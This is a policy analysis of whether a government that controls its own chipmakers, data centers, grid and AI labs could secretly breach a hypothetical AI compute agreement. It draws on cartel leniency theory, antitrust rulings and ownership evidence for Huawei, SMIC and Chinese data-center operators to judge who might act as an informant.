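# State-controlled AI supply chains and the missing informant: can one government break an AI agreement alone?

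## Why a secret AI project with several participants is easier to expose

An international AI agreement is a pact between governments that limits how anyone on their territory may develop or use artificial intelligence. Most proposals work through hardware, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can police ideas. Developers build the most capable AI models in training runs, in which thousands of specialized chips process data together for weeks or months. Governments have little reason to sign a limit that a rival could break without being detected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

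A covert breach is a hidden violation of such an agreement, and the main example here is a large undeclared cluster, a group of AI chips wired together to work on one task. A private company that wanted one would have to buy chips from one firm, lease a building from another and draw power from a local utility, and any of them might tell the authorities. A government that owns or directs its own chip factories, data centers, power grid and AI labs might not need any outsider to keep the secret. Whether a particular state has that much control has to be checked for each input, because it may control its electricity but not its memory chips.

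### The talks so far, and an example agreement

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no binding limit on AI. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side announced a cap on chips, clusters or training runs, or any way to check one. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

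In September the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither the dialogue nor the channel sets limits that a government could breach, so any discussion of breaches must, for now, assume a hypothetical agreement.

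Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to AI smarter than humans. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that lets inspectors compare chips of different makes.

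The example agreement here is simpler. Each party must declare every AI cluster on its territory with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and let inspectors check what the cluster is doing. Size matters because it determines how quickly a cluster can reach the total number of operations that Scher and colleagues would ban. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, 16 chips need about five years to reach the banned total, and 10,000 chips need about three days.

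Satellites would catch some undeclared AI clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building, so these sites are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out that a government that does try could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Informants matter because satellites could miss these hidden clusters.

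### What a hidden cluster needs

Each stage in the supply of an AI cluster is a link. A fab is a factory that makes chips. Its most demanding tools are for lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the most advanced kind; China's leading fabs use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in most leading AI chips. The table's suppliers for processors, memory and lithography are those that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

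| Link | What a covert breach needs | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | At least 10,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips | Designers such as Nvidia; TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory |
| Memory | HBM for every processor | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States |
| Chipmaking tools | Lithography machines and other fab equipment, with parts and servicing | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines, and other toolmakers |
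| Building | A hall with cooling, networking and backup power | Construction firms and makers of data center equipment |
| Electricity | About 10 megawatts, day and night, per 10,000 H100-equivalents | A utility or grid operator, or a power plant on the site |
| Skilled staff | People who can run the cluster and train a frontier model | AI labs and chip companies |

The upper rows contain very few companies, nearly all of them outside China. The building and electricity come from local suppliers almost everywhere. But a data center contains many specialized components besides its chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that the suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could help reveal a hidden data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands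 of people are able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication.

A government might not need all six links on the day it broke the agreement. Most existing clusters would come under inspection because their owners declare them, so the easiest breach is to leave one undeclared. The chipmaker, the memory supplier and the toolmaker did their part years earlier and may not know where their products ended up. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which is enough for many hidden clusters.

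Diverting new chips from a declared fab involves more people, because the fab, the packaging plant and the memory supplier all handle the goods during the breach. A secret fab would involve the most, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge one infeasible for frontier chips today because the plant would be too big and complex. But a state can keep using stockpiled foreign parts or tools after the supplier stops selling them, and from then on the supplier learns little new.

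A secret project is harder to hide when it has more participants, because any one of them can report it. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of reporting the breach in a given year. With one participant, the secret has a 95% chance of surviving the year. With six, the chance is 0.95^6, or about 74%, and it falls to about 40% over three years. The 5% is invented, but the pattern holds at other rates as long as the participants decide separately. If one minister decides for all six, there is only one chance of a report each year, and the minister who ordered the breach is the person least likely to make one.

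For that reason, the only participants that count are independent parties, meaning organizations that could refuse to take part in a breach, or report it, against the wishes of the government committing it. A participant defects when it breaks with the others and reports them.

### How leniency turns partners into informants

Competition authorities have long persuaded partners in secret schemes to turn on each other. Rival firms that secretly agree on prices form a cartel, and the proof is usually in the members' own files and memories. A leniency program spares or reduces punishment for the first member to report. The US Justice Department has had one since 1978, and in 1993 it made immunity automatic for a qualifying firm that comes forward before an investigation begins.

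The authority announces its offer of immunity in advance, so every cartel member knows about it. A firm that wants immunity must stop taking part, hand over its evidence and help with the case against the others. Only the first firm to come forward can get immunity. The second pays a fine, perhaps a smaller one in return for its help, and a firm that never comes forward pays in full. Each member therefore has to worry about its partners as well as the authority.

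In a hypothetical cartel of two firms, each firm earns $20 million if the cartel survives. The fine is $50 million. A firm that reports alone loses its cartel profit but pays no fine, so it ends up with nothing. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the fine, so each can expect to lose $25 million.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A +20, B +20 | A −50, B 0 |
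| **A reports** | A 0, B −50 | A −25, B −25 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A should stay silent too, because it gains 20 by staying silent and nothing by reporting. If A expects B to report, A should report as well, because it then loses 25 instead of 50. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to report. If A puts that probability at *p*, silence is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 50*p* and reporting is worth −25*p*, so silence is better only while *p* is below about 44%. A firm that has no idea what its partner will do, and therefore puts the probability at one half, should report.

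Without the leniency program, the firms would have no reason for this fear. A firm that reported would pay the same 50 as the other, so reporting could never leave it better off, and both firms know this.

The fear grows when the authority might find the cartel unaided. If there is a 20% chance of that, the value of joint silence falls from 20 to 6, and A should now report if it thinks B is more than 19% likely to report. If the chance that the authority finds the cartel unaided passes about 29%, reporting is the better choice whatever B does. Satellites, inspections and informants are therefore worth more together than separately, since a participant who thinks discovery is likely has more reason to report first.

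If both firms have the same owner, the owner adds up the two payoffs in each box. Joint silence brings 40, and every other box loses 50. The owner therefore orders both firms to keep quiet, and neither has to guess what the other will do. Even an amnesty covering both firms would bring the owner 0, compared with 40 for silence. A high enough risk of outside discovery could still push the owner to confess, but the firms no longer have the incentive to confess before each other that leniency relies on. Courts have tests for when two companies count as one, and these are a useful starting point for judging whether the parts of a state do too.

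### Who could offer immunity when there is no court above the parties

A competition authority can promise immunity because it also controls the punishment, but no one has that control over states. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council oversees the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China, the two governments most likely to suspect each other. Such a council could open a channel for reports and promise milder sanctions to a government that admits a violation, but it could not stop a government from jailing one of its own citizens for informing.

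Suppose the payoffs above apply to two organizations, A and B, inside the breaching state, and the government takes 100 from either one if it reports. Silence is again the better choice for each, whatever the other does. For A to gain by reporting while B keeps quiet, someone abroad would have to offer a reward worth more than 120 and deliver it where the government could not take it.

Foreign suppliers, by contrast, have governments that can make them a credible offer. The Netherlands could promise not to prosecute a toolmaker that reports an illegal sale by its own staff, and South Korea could do the same for a memory maker. The United States could keep a cooperating supplier off its sanctions lists. These are leniency offers in the full sense because the government making each offer controls the penalty, and a supplier with competitors has reason to worry that one of them will come forward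 first.

For individuals, the closest precedent is a reward scheme. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report securities violations 10 to 30% of the resulting sanctions. Three insiders who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. An engineer inside a state program would also want money, but would most want a safe place to live with their family, which only a foreign government can provide.

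### The claim to test

A state AI stack is a chain of chip design, chipmaking, memory, data centers, electricity and AI labs that one government owns or directs. This section examines the claim that such a stack leaves nobody to defect. Wasil and colleagues give the claim some support in their list of ways a government might evade detection. A government with a complete stack could use two of them: making chips at home, which defeats the analysis of customs records, and keeping the organization small, which reduces the number of potential whistleblowers.

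The claim that one government can break an AI agreement alone fails if any of three things is true. First, the parts of the state may not be united. A chipmaker with private shareholders, a provincial power company and a ministry in Beijing can have different interests, and formal ownership does not determine who obeys whom. Second, the supply chain may still include foreign suppliers, perhaps only for spare parts or a chemical, who may or may not know enough to reveal a breach. Third, individuals may reveal the project even though their employers never would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a measure aimed at these individuals, under which world leaders would publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense even if a superior ordered it.

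## How to tell whether two organizations are independent

Six questions help determine whether an organization might expose a covert breach. Four concern its independence: whether it has its own owners, who appoints its managers, whether it could refuse an order, and whether it would suffer if the breach came to light. The other two concern its ability to report: whether it knows enough, and whether there is anyone it can safely report to.

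Independence and ability need separate scores because an organization that lacks either is unlikely to report a violation. A foreign chemical company may have private shareholders and a reputation to protect, yet not know that its product ended up in a hidden fab. A state laboratory carrying out the forbidden training run knows all about it, but its director takes orders from the ministry that wants it kept secret.

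A company that would lose its foreign customers over a breach has its own reason not to take part in one. But once it has taken part, fear of losing those customers may keep it quiet unless someone offers it leniency.

Competition law offers the most practical guidance on independence. It forbids certain agreements between separate firms, so judges and regulators often have to decide first whether two companies count as separate.

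### A parent company and its subsidiary

In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a company can conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, in 1972. A former Regal executive then founded a rival and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier called Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a letter threatening to protect its rights, and two days later Yoder backed out, which delayed the rival's opening by nine months.

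A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against the newcomer but that Yoder had not joined them, so the only conspirators were a parent and its own subsidiary. The damages, tripled under antitrust law, came to about $7.5 million. The trial judge had told the jury to consider whether the parent and subsidiary had separate managers, offices, clients and bank accounts, and an appeals court accepted that approach.

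The Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to three. The majority wrote that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have a "complete unity of interest", and that the parent can take full control whenever the subsidiary stops serving it. So it doesn't matter how loosely the parent manages the subsidiary day to day. Regal had operated in much the same way when it was a division of its previous owner, with no separate legal existence.

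This reasoning applies well to a covert breach. A state-owned company may choose its own suppliers, compete for customers and argue with its ministry for years, and still have to obey when the government gives an order it cares strongly about. An order to hide a large AI cluster would be of that kind, so the company's everyday freedom is weak evidence about how it would respond.

The Court limited its ruling to subsidiaries that the parent wholly owns. It noted an older case in which an American company held 30% of one foreign partner and 50% of another without controlling either. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how to treat a state company that has sold some of its shares to private investors. For such a company, the power to appoint managers is usually better evidence of control than the size of the state's stake.

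### Separate teams under one name

In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the opposite problem, a single organization that might really be several. Until 1963 each football team managed its own trademarks, according to the law firm Dorsey (2019). The teams then formed a joint company, NFL Properties, to license them. NFL Properties later gave Reebok the exclusive right to make caps with the logos of all 32 teams, according to Wolters Kluwer's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League*. This shut out American Needle, a rival cap maker, which sued.

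The Supreme Court held that the NFL teams were separate entities when they licensed their trademarks, even though they did so through one company. The test is whether an agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking". Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* quotes the main reasons. Each team has its own owners and managers, and the teams compete for fans and players. To a company that makes hats, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are two possible suppliers of trademarks.

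A national AI consortium could have the same structure as the football teams' joint company. If private companies pool their chips under one government-approved name, each may remain independent, with its own investors and its own business to lose. But the teams had set up their company themselves, and nobody outside the league could give orders to all 32. A government might be able to order every member of a consortium to act, so an analyst still has to ask whether each one could refuse.

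### Companies with the same government as owner

The European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016) applied similar reasoning to Chinese state companies. The French utility EDF and China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) planned to build nuclear power stations together at three sites in Britain. Under the EU's merger rules, the Commission could review the deal only if each partner had more than €250 million of sales in the EU. CGN's own sales were too low, but they easily passed the threshold when combined with those of other Chinese state energy companies, so CGN argued that it was independent of those companies and of the state.

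The Commission asked whether CGN decided its strategy, business plan and budget without the state, and whether the state could make or help its companies coordinate. Central SASAC, the body that holds the Chinese central government's shares in its companies, owned 90% of CGN. Guangdong province owned the rest.

CGN pointed to a Chinese law that separates government from business operations. It had no directors in common with SASAC, and its confidentiality policy barred it from sharing secrets with other state companies. SASAC had appointed seven of CGN's nine directors but could remove them only for misconduct.

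The Commission was not persuaded. The same Chinese law let SASAC appoint and remove senior managers, judge their performance, and reward or punish them. State companies had to send SASAC their annual investment plans and report any project they added later. There was also evidence of coordination in practice. In 2014 CGN had joined its rival China National Nuclear Corporation in an industry alliance, which the government directed them to form partly to limit competition between them abroad. Separate boards and confidentiality rules did not stop SASAC from influencing CGN's strategy.

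The Commission therefore counted CGN together with the other energy companies under Central SASAC and then approved the deal. The journalist Michelle Price reported that this was the first time the Commission had publicly treated all the state companies in a Chinese sector as a single entity.

The decision is useful for judging the electricity link, but it covers only energy companies that the central government owns. The Commission left open whether provincial owners belong to the same group. The decision also rests mostly on what SASAC had the power to do, with only a few examples of what it had done. For a covert breach, though, the power matters more, because a government could leave it unused for years and then use it once.

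Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* points out that if state companies are found to be one unit, agreements among them might fall outside EU competition law. If they did, a company that reported such an agreement would have no offense to seek leniency for.

### A cartel that the government said it had ordered

A state can also direct companies without acting as their owner, as China did with its vitamin C exporters. American buyers sued four Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices. The companies largely accepted that they had done so, but said Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first official appearance in a U.S. court.

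*Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes how the system worked. From 2002, an exporter needed an official seal on each contract from an industry chamber supervised by the ministry. The chamber gave its seal only if the price was at least an agreed minimum, then $3.35 per kilogram. It also called the manufacturers to meetings where they tried to agree on higher prices.

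Three of the four manufacturers settled, for a total of $33.5 million. The fourth, Hebei Welcome, went to trial with its parent company and lost in 2013, and the judge ordered them to pay almost $148 million. The appeals court overturned that judgment in 2016 because it felt bound by the ministry's account of Chinese law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should give such an account "respectful consideration" but need not accept it (Paul, Weiss, 2018). The appeals court reconsidered the case in 2021, still decided by two votes to one that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate, and ordered the case dismissed.

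The companies that settled paid $33.5 million, while the dismissal wiped out the judgment against the two that refused to settle and relied on the government's defense. That outcome gives a company little encouragement to defect from a scheme its government ordered. Foreign penalties are much less effective when a government is willing to defend the companies that obeyed it.

However, the manufacturers did not behave like one company. In June 2003, six of them agreed not to sell below $9.20 per kilogram, and within a few weeks all six were quoting less. They kept to the $3.35 minimum, which officials checked contract by contract. They disobeyed where it was profitable and nobody was checking, and even then they only cut their prices. American buyers, not the manufacturers, took the matter to court. A government hiding an AI cluster would probably enforce secrecy at least as strictly as these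 officials enforced the minimum price.

The case also shows why a government's statements about how much it controls may be unreliable. In 2002 China told the World Trade Organization it had given up administering vitamin C exports. Later the ministry told the American court that coordination had been compulsory, and called the earlier statement irrelevant because it came from a different context. The dissenting judge thought Chinese law had required a minimum price at most, and that the companies had chosen to fix higher prices. One of their executives had testified that the chamber did not care what they charged above the minimum. Under an AI agreement, a government might prefer to describe its companies as independent, so appointments, penalties and past behavior are better evidence than its description.

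### The case that China's government is not one actor

Many political scientists would say that these legal decisions make the Chinese state look more united than it is. In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, which holds that local governments and agencies reshape Beijing's policies to suit their own goals as they carry them out. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha 2009) describes it as the most durable framework for studying Chinese politics.

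*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) describes how authority below the very top of the Chinese state is split among ministries, provinces and other bodies, which often cannot give orders to one another. A large project needs the agreement of several of them, so each has something close to a veto and can bargain for what it wants. The reforms that began in the late 1970s strengthened this tendency, because local governments gained money from outside the central budget and officials became less likely to be purged or demoted for backing a proposal that lost.

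On this view, a ministry that wanted a hidden AI cluster might need land from a city, power from a grid company and chips that another agency had already claimed. Any of these organizations could stall or demand something in return, so the ministry could not simply order the cluster built.

Mertha argues that more people have since learned to use these divisions, including journalists, campaigners and officials whose agencies once had no say. Supporters of a dam near Dujiangyan presented it as economic development for western China, while opponents called it a threat to an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old, which gave cultural heritage officials a legitimate reason to join the dispute. Similarly, government earthquake experts can criticize a dam without much risk, because geology is their job.

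President Xi Jinping has since centralized power, but perhaps not enough to make the theory obsolete. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *Policy process under Xi Jinping’s administration* tests the theory on military-civil fusion, Xi's program to combine defense and civilian industry. This is a good test because a secret AI project might draw on both. Since 2017, Xi has chaired a commission in charge of the program, which his predecessor never managed to set up. Yet the state planning agency, SASAC and the military seemed to have different goals, and about a dozen powerful defense conglomerates had their own positions to protect. The essay finds more central control but cannot conclude that the fragmentation is over.

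### Rivals inside a government are not informants

The theory convincingly explains how Chinese agencies compete for money and projects, but it gives much less reason to think that one of them would report another to a foreign body.

Supporters of the fragmented authoritarianism model acknowledge that its evidence came mainly from economic agencies, where foreign researchers had the best access. Other studies in Lieberthal and Lampton's book found less bargaining over personnel and education, and no sign that reform had made bargaining more important in the military, though information on the military was scarce. Even in the 1980s, hardly anyone seriously questioned the top leaders' right to make whatever decision they liked. Mertha likewise expects very little deviation from the government's line on subjects such as Taiwan and Tibet. A covert breach of an AI agreement, if ordered by the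 leadership, would have more in common with those subjects than with a dam project.

The rivals also want things that only their own government can give them, such as a larger provincial budget from Beijing. The heritage officials who opposed the dam were making a permitted argument to people who could grant their request. If they had told foreign inspectors about a secret military project, they would have risked prison with nothing to gain from their government. Mertha's campaigners succeed because they accept the system's rules, which don't allow them to report the state to its rivals abroad.

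Fragmentation still matters in two ways. An agency that can stall or bargain has some power to refuse, so its score should be a little higher. A project that needs many approvals also creates delays, arguments and paperwork that a foreign intelligence service might notice, even if nobody means to reveal anything.

The theory is most useful when the national leadership did not order the breach. Suppose a province hides a cluster from Beijing to help a local AI company. A rival province or a national grid company could report it to the central government, which has the power to protect them and may want to stop the breach. Beijing might still handle the matter without telling anyone abroad. The grid company could therefore be independent if the province ordered the breach, but not if the national leadership did. An analyst has to specify who gave the order before scoring any organization.

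### Scoring an organization

An organization gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each question in the table. It counts as an independent party if it scores at least 5 out of 8 on the four independence questions and does not score zero on the one about refusing an order. A zero there rules out independence because, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Copperweld*, other signs of separateness count for little if someone else can take control at any moment. An independent party is a possible informant only if it also scores at least 1 on each of the two reporting questions. The cutoffs are judgment calls, so an organization that scores close to one should be reassessed.

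| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | | | |
| Does it have its own owners? | The government owns all or nearly all of it | The government and outside investors both have large stakes | Outside investors own all or nearly all of it |
| Who appoints its managers? | The government | The government has a veto or strong influence | Its owners or board, without the government |
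| Could it refuse an order? | No, the government could replace its managers or take control | It could stall or bargain | Yes, and the law or a foreign government would protect it |
| Would it suffer if the breach were found? | No, or the government would cover its losses | It would lose some business | It would face prosecution or lose its main customers |
| **Ability to report** | | | |
| Does it know enough? | It sees nothing unusual | It sees suspicious signs | It could identify the site, the chips or the training run |
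| Is there anyone safe to report to? | No one beyond the government's reach | Yes, but its staff or property would be exposed | Yes, an authority that could protect it |

Suppose, for example, that China's leaders had ordered CGN in 2016 to supply a hidden cluster directly from one of its power plants. CGN gets zero for its owners, its managers and its power to refuse. It gets 1 point for what it would suffer, because it could have lost the British projects in a scandal. Its total is 1 out of 8, far below the cutoff. It might earn another point for noticing a large, steady demand for power from an unexplained building, but it would have had no one safe to tell.

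## Who controls China's chipmakers, data centers, power grid and AI labs

State companies operate at every link of China's AI supply chain, but private companies design its leading AI chips and train its best-known models. An order from China's national leadership for all of these companies to help hide a cluster would be the hardest for them to refuse, so any company that counts as independent in that case would probably count as independent in easier cases too.

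### Who owns Huawei

Huawei, a telecom equipment maker, is also China's biggest developer of AI chips. It is the most important company to score because it takes part in so many links in the supply chain. It designs the Ascend line of AI chips, is building its own fabs and runs its own data centers. It has also invested in 97 other companies through its investment arm, Hubble, according to *Semiconductors*, an industry profile by the German research institute MERICS.

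On paper, Huawei looks independent of the state. Its *Corporate Fact Sheet* describes a private company owned entirely by 169,054 employees and retirees. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 0.59%.

A trade union committee is the registered holder of almost 99% of the shares in Huawei's parent company, and Chinese trade unions are public bodies. Balding and Clarke (2019) argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* that if this union works as Chinese unions generally do, Huawei may in effect be state-owned. They were more confident that the employees do not control it. According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei replied that the committee existed to meet legal requirements and only oversaw after-hours activities such as badminton and hiking.

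In *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, the legal scholar Colin Hawes explains how Huawei's trade union came to be registered as a shareholder. In the early 1990s employees of many Chinese firms were selling their shares on an unregulated market, so the government banned transfers to outsiders. In 1997 Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, told firms to set up a committee to look after employees' shares. The committee was not a legal person, so under the rules the firm's trade union registered as the shareholder instead, in name only and with no power to make decisions.

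Huawei employees' shares are closer to a right to share in the profits than to ordinary stock. Employees cannot sell the shares, and Huawei buys them back when employees leave. Employees elect 115 representatives, who choose the board, but 32 of the 115 seats seem to go to senior managers automatically, and Ren can veto important decisions.

Hawes finds no credible evidence that the government or any other outsider has picked Huawei's directors or senior managers. Clarke has since accepted that state ownership was hypothetical and depended on the union having real control. Huawei therefore gets 2 points for its owners and 2 for its managers.

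But a company can do what the government wants without belonging to it, as the vitamin C exporters did. Hawes warns that private ownership does not prove Huawei is independent. Huawei grew in the 1990s partly by sharing profits with officials and with the staff of state telecom companies, and it later expanded abroad alongside the government's trade missions.

### SMIC's shareholders and directors

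SMIC makes chips to other companies' designs, including Huawei's Ascend chips. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and outside investors hold most of them. Two state investors have large stakes, according to shareholder disclosures collected in Lixinger's *中芯国际(00981)*. China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a state telecom equipment company, reported holding 14.99% in April 2025. The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, reported holding 8.96% in January 2026.

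Together that is less than a quarter of the company, but the board looks much more like a state enterprise's. Of the nine directors listed in SMIC's 2025 annual report, five come from state companies or funds. The chairman, Liu Xunfeng, used to be Communist Party secretary and chairman of Shanghai Huayi, a state chemical group. Two more have held senior posts at CICT, and another two work for the Big Fund or the firm that manages it. The other four are independent directors, three of them professors at Chinese universities.

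SMIC's head of finance, Wu Junfeng, was previously chief accountant of CGN, the nuclear company that told the European Commission it was independent of other state firms. Wu also sat on the standing committee of CGN's Party committee. One career proves little, but together with the board it suggests SMIC recruits its leaders from the same pool as the state companies. SMIC gets 1 point for its owners and 1 for its managers.

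### The memory maker and the Shenzhen fabs

CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM. The city of Hefei founded it in 2016 with GigaDevice, a private chip designer. City, provincial and national funds still hold large stakes alongside private investors. This mix is similar to SMIC's, so CXMT gets the same scores.

The ownership of another group of chip companies is harder to establish. Reports have linked about 11 fabs to Huawei, which denies the connection. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis of China's chip industry, describes the industry as splitting into two blocs, one led by SMIC and the other by Huawei, and places roughly 2,000 companies in Huawei's network.

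Shenzhen's city government has a large role in that network. Through its investment companies, it controls SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, and it funds PXW, a fab where SiCarrier tests them. A third company, SwaySure, could eventually supply memory. Media reports place SwaySure in Huawei's network, and the United States restricted exports to it in December 2024. People in the industry say SwaySure is still working on fairly ordinary processors.

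Huawei's denial matters less to the independence scores than it might seem. Even if Huawei does not direct these companies, Shenzhen's government still has a strong hold over at least two of them, and those two could hardly inform on Beijing safely. If Huawei does direct them, the supply chain has fewer independent parties. One group of managers would oversee the chip's design, the tools and the fab, and the companies would have no more reason to race each other to confess than two firms with the same owner.

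### The quarrel between Huawei and SMIC

The two blocs do not get on well. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, the central authorities pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its capacity for advanced chips, and SMIC gave in. Huawei's designs push SMIC's Dutch lithography machines beyond what they were built for, and many of the chips come out faulty. Huawei's affiliates have also hired engineers away from the rest of the industry. If Huawei's own fabs succeed, it could move most of its advanced orders away from SMIC.

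Each side has supporters in government. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, support Huawei's leading role. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence. The dispute has become public. After a trade show in Shenzhen in October 2025, a commentator accused SiCarrier and the city government of exaggerating SiCarrier's progress to raise its future share price. The censors seem not to have removed the criticism.

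This fits the theory of fragmented authoritarianism well. Agencies and companies compete for money, engineers and factory time, and they can lobby Beijing for all three. SMIC managed to keep a limited amount of capacity for Huawei's competitors, such as Biren and Moore Threads, and planned to give them more in 2026.

But SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to a customer that is trying to replace it. If it could not refuse an order that damaged its business, it is unlikely to refuse one the leadership has classified as a state secret. This is the best available evidence for giving SMIC zero on the question about refusing.

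A Chinese supplier that wanted to inform would also have trouble finding anyone safe to tell. In 2024 the national semiconductor association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry. The commerce ministry has since blacklisted TechInsights, a foreign firm that takes chips apart to see who made them. TechInsights had reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made chips from Huawei designs it received through a third party. If Beijing punishes a foreign company for analyzing chips, a Chinese supplier would expect worse for handing over delivery records.

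### How many organizations run the data centers

China's data centers provide the strongest evidence against treating the country as literally one actor. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, 106 operating and 101 only announced. Strider is a private intelligence company, and SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI.

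They found 318 organizations that own or operate the centers or supply their AI technology. Of these, 228 are companies, 77 are government bodies (mostly local), and 13 are universities or research institutes. Adding the companies' direct parents brings the total to 856. At least 88 of the 856 have documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under US restrictions.

Many organizations take part, and roughly nine in ten have no such tie on record. But 856 is a poor estimate of how many might report a hidden cluster, because it covers the whole country and a breach needs only one site. Huawei and two state-owned companies founded the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, one of the largest in southwest China. An underwater data center off Hainan island also has three partners, one of them wholly owned by the provincial government.

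The count is also weak evidence about control. Strider and SCSP looked only one level up for parent companies, so two firms with different parents may still have the same owner above them. They also screened for military and sanctions ties, not state ownership. Their screen would clear a city government that answers to Beijing but has no military business, and it would flag a private company that sells software to the army, even though that company may have its own owners and managers.

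### State telecoms, private clouds and the national network

China's three big telecom companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, belong to the central government through SASAC, and all three run data centers and cloud services. They also own most of the fiber that connects other companies' data centers. Like CGN, they score zero on owners, managers and refusing an order. They also score zero on what they would lose, because the United States has already shut them out of most of its telecom market.

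China's private cloud companies have outside owners. Alibaba, the largest, has shareholders all over the world, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

State and private operators often work side by side. NetEase reports that the city of Qingyang in northwestern China has 11 data centers. Their operators include two state companies, China Telecom and the power-plant builder China Energy Engineering Group, and two private ones, Kingsoft Cloud and Chindata. In a cluster like this, a private company's staff would almost certainly notice a large new building next door, but they would have no way of knowing what its chips were doing.

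China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for a national integrated computing network, which would link data centers across the country so that customers can use them somewhat like a power grid. A government campaign brings in the telecom companies to make the connections faster and more reliable, according to a document translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

A network like this would give Beijing a better view of who has computing power and how much of it is in use. That would make it harder for a province to hide a cluster from the central government, but it would not expose a cluster that the central government itself kept off the network.

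For now, Beijing does not fully control what gets built. A 2023 policy required officials to put 60% of new computing capacity in designated hubs, with "rigid implementation". Strider and SCSP read the stern wording as a sign that earlier projects had ignored the plan. President Xi has since scolded local officials for overinvesting, asking whether every province really needs to develop AI and computing power, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. But these provinces were chasing growth and subsidies, and overbuilding is much safer than revealing a secret data center. The surplus might even help a government that wanted to hide something, because a half-empty data center has finished space with power and cooling already in place.

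### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest for AI, shows how few organizations a large site may need. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size for the research group Epoch AI by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling has to remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred, colored fan blades in some images showed that the fans were turning.

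They then worked out which chips Huawei probably had available when each building opened. They estimate that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) forecasts that the fourth building will open in late December and bring the total to about 104,000 H100-equivalents.

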